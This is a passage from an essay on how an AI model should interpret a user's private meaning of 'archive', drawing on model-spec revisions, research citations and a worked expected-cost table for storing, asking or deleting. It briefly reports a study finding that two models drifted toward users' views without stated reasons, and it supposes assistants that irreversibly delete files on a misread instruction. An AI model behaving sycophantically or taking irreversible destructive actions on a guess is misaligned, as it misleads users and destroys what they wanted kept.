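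Different models also resolve such conflicts differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how strongly models' responses favored or opposed particular values in 300,000 scenarios. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of them, and high disagreement often coincided with problems in OpenAI's written guidelines. The study concerns values rather than vocabulary, so it doesn't show how often models would differ over "archive". But it gives some reason to doubt that a written principle would make them all treat the user's files the same way.

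Razeghi also concludes that a test of whether models can learn one user's meaning should let them respond freely. A model that receives an unclear request can ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited. Tests that present two finished answers and record which one the model prefers can't show how often it would have asked. If the only choices are "files stored" and "files deleted", a model that would have checked with the user looks no better than one that would have guessed.

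A model may also agree with a user too readily. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a user and a model may both say "fairness" but apply the word by different criteria. If the model adopts the user's wording because the user is insistent, it hides this difference. They recommend what they call *repair*, in which a model changes its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or an argument it hadn't considered, and states that reason. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, each tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions without much repair.

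The user with the files has the last word on what she wants, and she isn't asking the assistant to agree with her about a contested value, so it gives up nothing by going along with her use of "archive". But her usage can mislead people who don't know about it, as it did in her signed report about a client's records. The assistant can avoid this by acting on her meaning and reporting in ordinary words that it has permanently deleted the files.

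In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's account of scorekeeping to argue that only the human side of an exchange with a language model involves norms. The model produces sentences, but people decide whether they are correct and answer for the consequences. Fenoglio thinks a more capable model wouldn't change this, because having commitments depends on one's position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction each other. No test of the model's behavior could establish that it has such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

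If this is right, an assistant that records what each user means by "archive" isn't keeping score in Brandom's sense, however accurate its records are. But it can still predict what a user wants, and accurate prediction may be all she needs from it. Fenoglio's account also doesn't favor common usage over her own, because it places the standard of correctness with people but leaves open whether those people are the user, her colleagues or English speakers in general. Its implication for who should take risks is clearer. If only people can answer for a wrongful deletion, there is a good reason to let a person confirm deletions beforehand.

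### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 29, 2026 revision, says that models must interpret the specific instructions they receive and also understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

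The revised Model Spec warns against overdoing this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticizes both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to facts she has overlooked, and may raise them with her. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI's example is someone about to send an angry email. The model can help them reconsider, but they decide whether to send it.

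The user with the files has already decided to delete them, so an assistant that acts on that decision isn't predicting a change of mind. But it may be wrong about what she has decided, and then it would be substituting its own guess for her choice.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use memories and other context. Under this section, a model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions from the same person or from someone with more authority.

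Much as Razeghi would expect, someone has to decide what "archive these files" means before this last rule can apply. If the instruction has its ordinary meaning, the rule forbids deleting the files, because the assistant has only inferred that the user likes files deleted. But the assistant may instead have inferred what she is instructing it to do. If the instruction has her meaning, she has explicitly asked for deletion and the rule doesn't forbid it.

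The advice to ask before taking actions that could do serious damage is more useful here. OpenAI (2025) had already told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about a user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Deleting files is such an action. The October 2026 document gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. This is an easy case because the change is a warning. When a stranger says "archive", nothing in the order suggests she means anything unusual, so a new assistant has no particular reason to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

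*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also added a default of following relevant social norms. These norms are about how to behave towards people, and an assistant could follow them while using a word in one person's private sense. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's document because the constitution emphasizes character and virtue over rules of action. The two approaches may lead to the same result here, since a conscientious person who wasn't sure what the user meant would probably ask her before destroying anything, even without a rule requiring it.

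### Three policies

An assistant could take every word in its common sense, whatever it knows about the speaker. This *communal reading* works best for instructions such as a company's standing order, which dozens of assistants must carry out in the same way and colleagues must be able to check. Typically, it fails because the assistant can't learn from a user's corrections. If she explains in March that she wanted her files deleted, the assistant still puts the next batch into storage in April.

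Reading a word by its shared meaning isn't always the cautious choice, either. Suppose another user says "delete" when he wants files hidden from his screen. An assistant that insists on the dictionary meaning will destroy the files, even if it has a record of him using the word his own way for years.

An *individual reading* relies on the speaker's own record and gives little or no weight to how other people talk. It works best between partners with a shared history, like the directors and matchers in the later tangram rounds. The user could write "archive March" and get what she wanted. But this policy fails when the record is short or misleading. An assistant that had learned Clara's usage from her one slip of the tongue would delete the next files she asked it to archive, when she wanted to keep them. The record may also not be entirely hers if a colleague sometimes uses her account.

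Under the third policy, common usage is a *default* that evidence about the speaker can override. Agency law has much the same rule for human agents. The policy suits an assistant that serves both ordinary and unusual speakers and doesn't know at first which kind a new user is. It can start by giving her words their common meaning, then gradually adjust to her usage.

When this policy fails, it is typically because the assistant misjudges the evidence. If it stores a user's files and hears no complaint, it may conclude that she wanted them stored, when she just hasn't looked. It could also delete files that a user wanted kept and take her silence for approval, when she hasn't noticed yet. Silence is weak evidence, especially about old files that nobody expects to open soon. The assistant must also decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on the stakes and on what the user probably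 means.

### Working through the archive case

Suppose that, based on common usage, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.05 that this user means "delete" by "archive" and 0.95 that she means "store". The assistant then finds records of earlier exchanges in which she asked a helper to archive some files, the helper deleted them, and she thanked him for getting rid of them. Suppose each such exchange is six times as likely if she means "delete" as it is if she means "store".

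The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.05 is odds of 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Each exchange multiplies the odds by six, so after *n* exchanges they are:

odds = 6ⁿ / 19

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. After one exchange, the odds are 6 to 19, so the probability is 6/25, or 0.24.

Mistakes also have costs. Say that wrongly deleting the files costs 100, because nobody can get them back, and wrongly storing them costs 1, because she will be annoyed and have to ask again. Asking her costs 0.5 for the interruption. If *p* is the probability that she means "delete", the expected costs are:

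- Storing: *p* × 1
- Deleting: (1 − *p*) × 100
- Asking: 0.5

| Past exchanges | Probability of "delete" | Cost of storing | Cost of deleting | Cost of asking | Best act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.5 | Store |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 76 | 0.5 | Store |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 34.5 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 8.1 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Ask |
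| 5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.24 | 0.5 | Delete |

After two exchanges, "delete" is the more likely meaning, and after four the assistant can be almost certain of it. It should still ask, because even a small chance of destroying files she wants is worse than a brief interruption. With these penalties, it should store the files while the probability that she means "delete" is below 0.5, delete them only when it is above 0.995, and ask in between. If it cannot ask, it should keep storing them after four exchanges and delete them only after five.

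The other two policies do worse. An assistant that follows the communal reading stores the files however many exchanges it has seen, with a loss of nearly 1 each time. We can represent the individual reading as an assistant that ignores common usage and starts from even odds. After three exchanges, it would put the probability at 0.995 and delete the files. Her usage is rare enough that the correct figure is 0.92, so the expected loss from deleting them is 8.1 rather than the 0.46 it calculates.

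All these numbers are invented, and changing them can change the best act. If the assistant can put the files in a trash folder and recover them for a month, wrongly deleting them might be a loss of only 2. It should then delete them after three exchanges. A reversible deletion is the kind of limited alternative Razeghi mentions, and it may be better than asking a question if the user is busy.

The table may also overstate how much evidence the exchanges provide. If the same helper wrote all the records and tended to exaggerate her thanks, the second record adds little to the first. Suppose the first exchange still multiplies the odds by six but each later one only doubles them. Five exchanges then give a probability of 0.83, and the assistant should ask instead of deleting.

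The assistant has to be careful much sooner with the man who says "delete" when he means hiding files. Suppose only one person in a thousand uses the word that way, and the loss from wrongly deleting files is again 100. For a stranger, the expected loss from taking "delete" at face value is 0.1, so asking isn't worth the trouble. A single past exchange that is six times as likely under the unusual meaning raises the expected loss to about 0.6, which justifies asking even though the ordinary meaning is still more than 99 percent likely.

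The table also understates the value of asking, because it counts only one order. If the user will give three such orders and the assistant will learn nothing between them, then after one past exchange, storing the files every time has a total expected loss of 0.72. Asking once has a loss of 0.5, provided the answer covers future orders too. The assistant should therefore ask both whether she wants these files permanently deleted and whether she always means that by "archive". If she says yes to both, the assistant has her own explanation of the word and no longer has to infer its meaning from old records.
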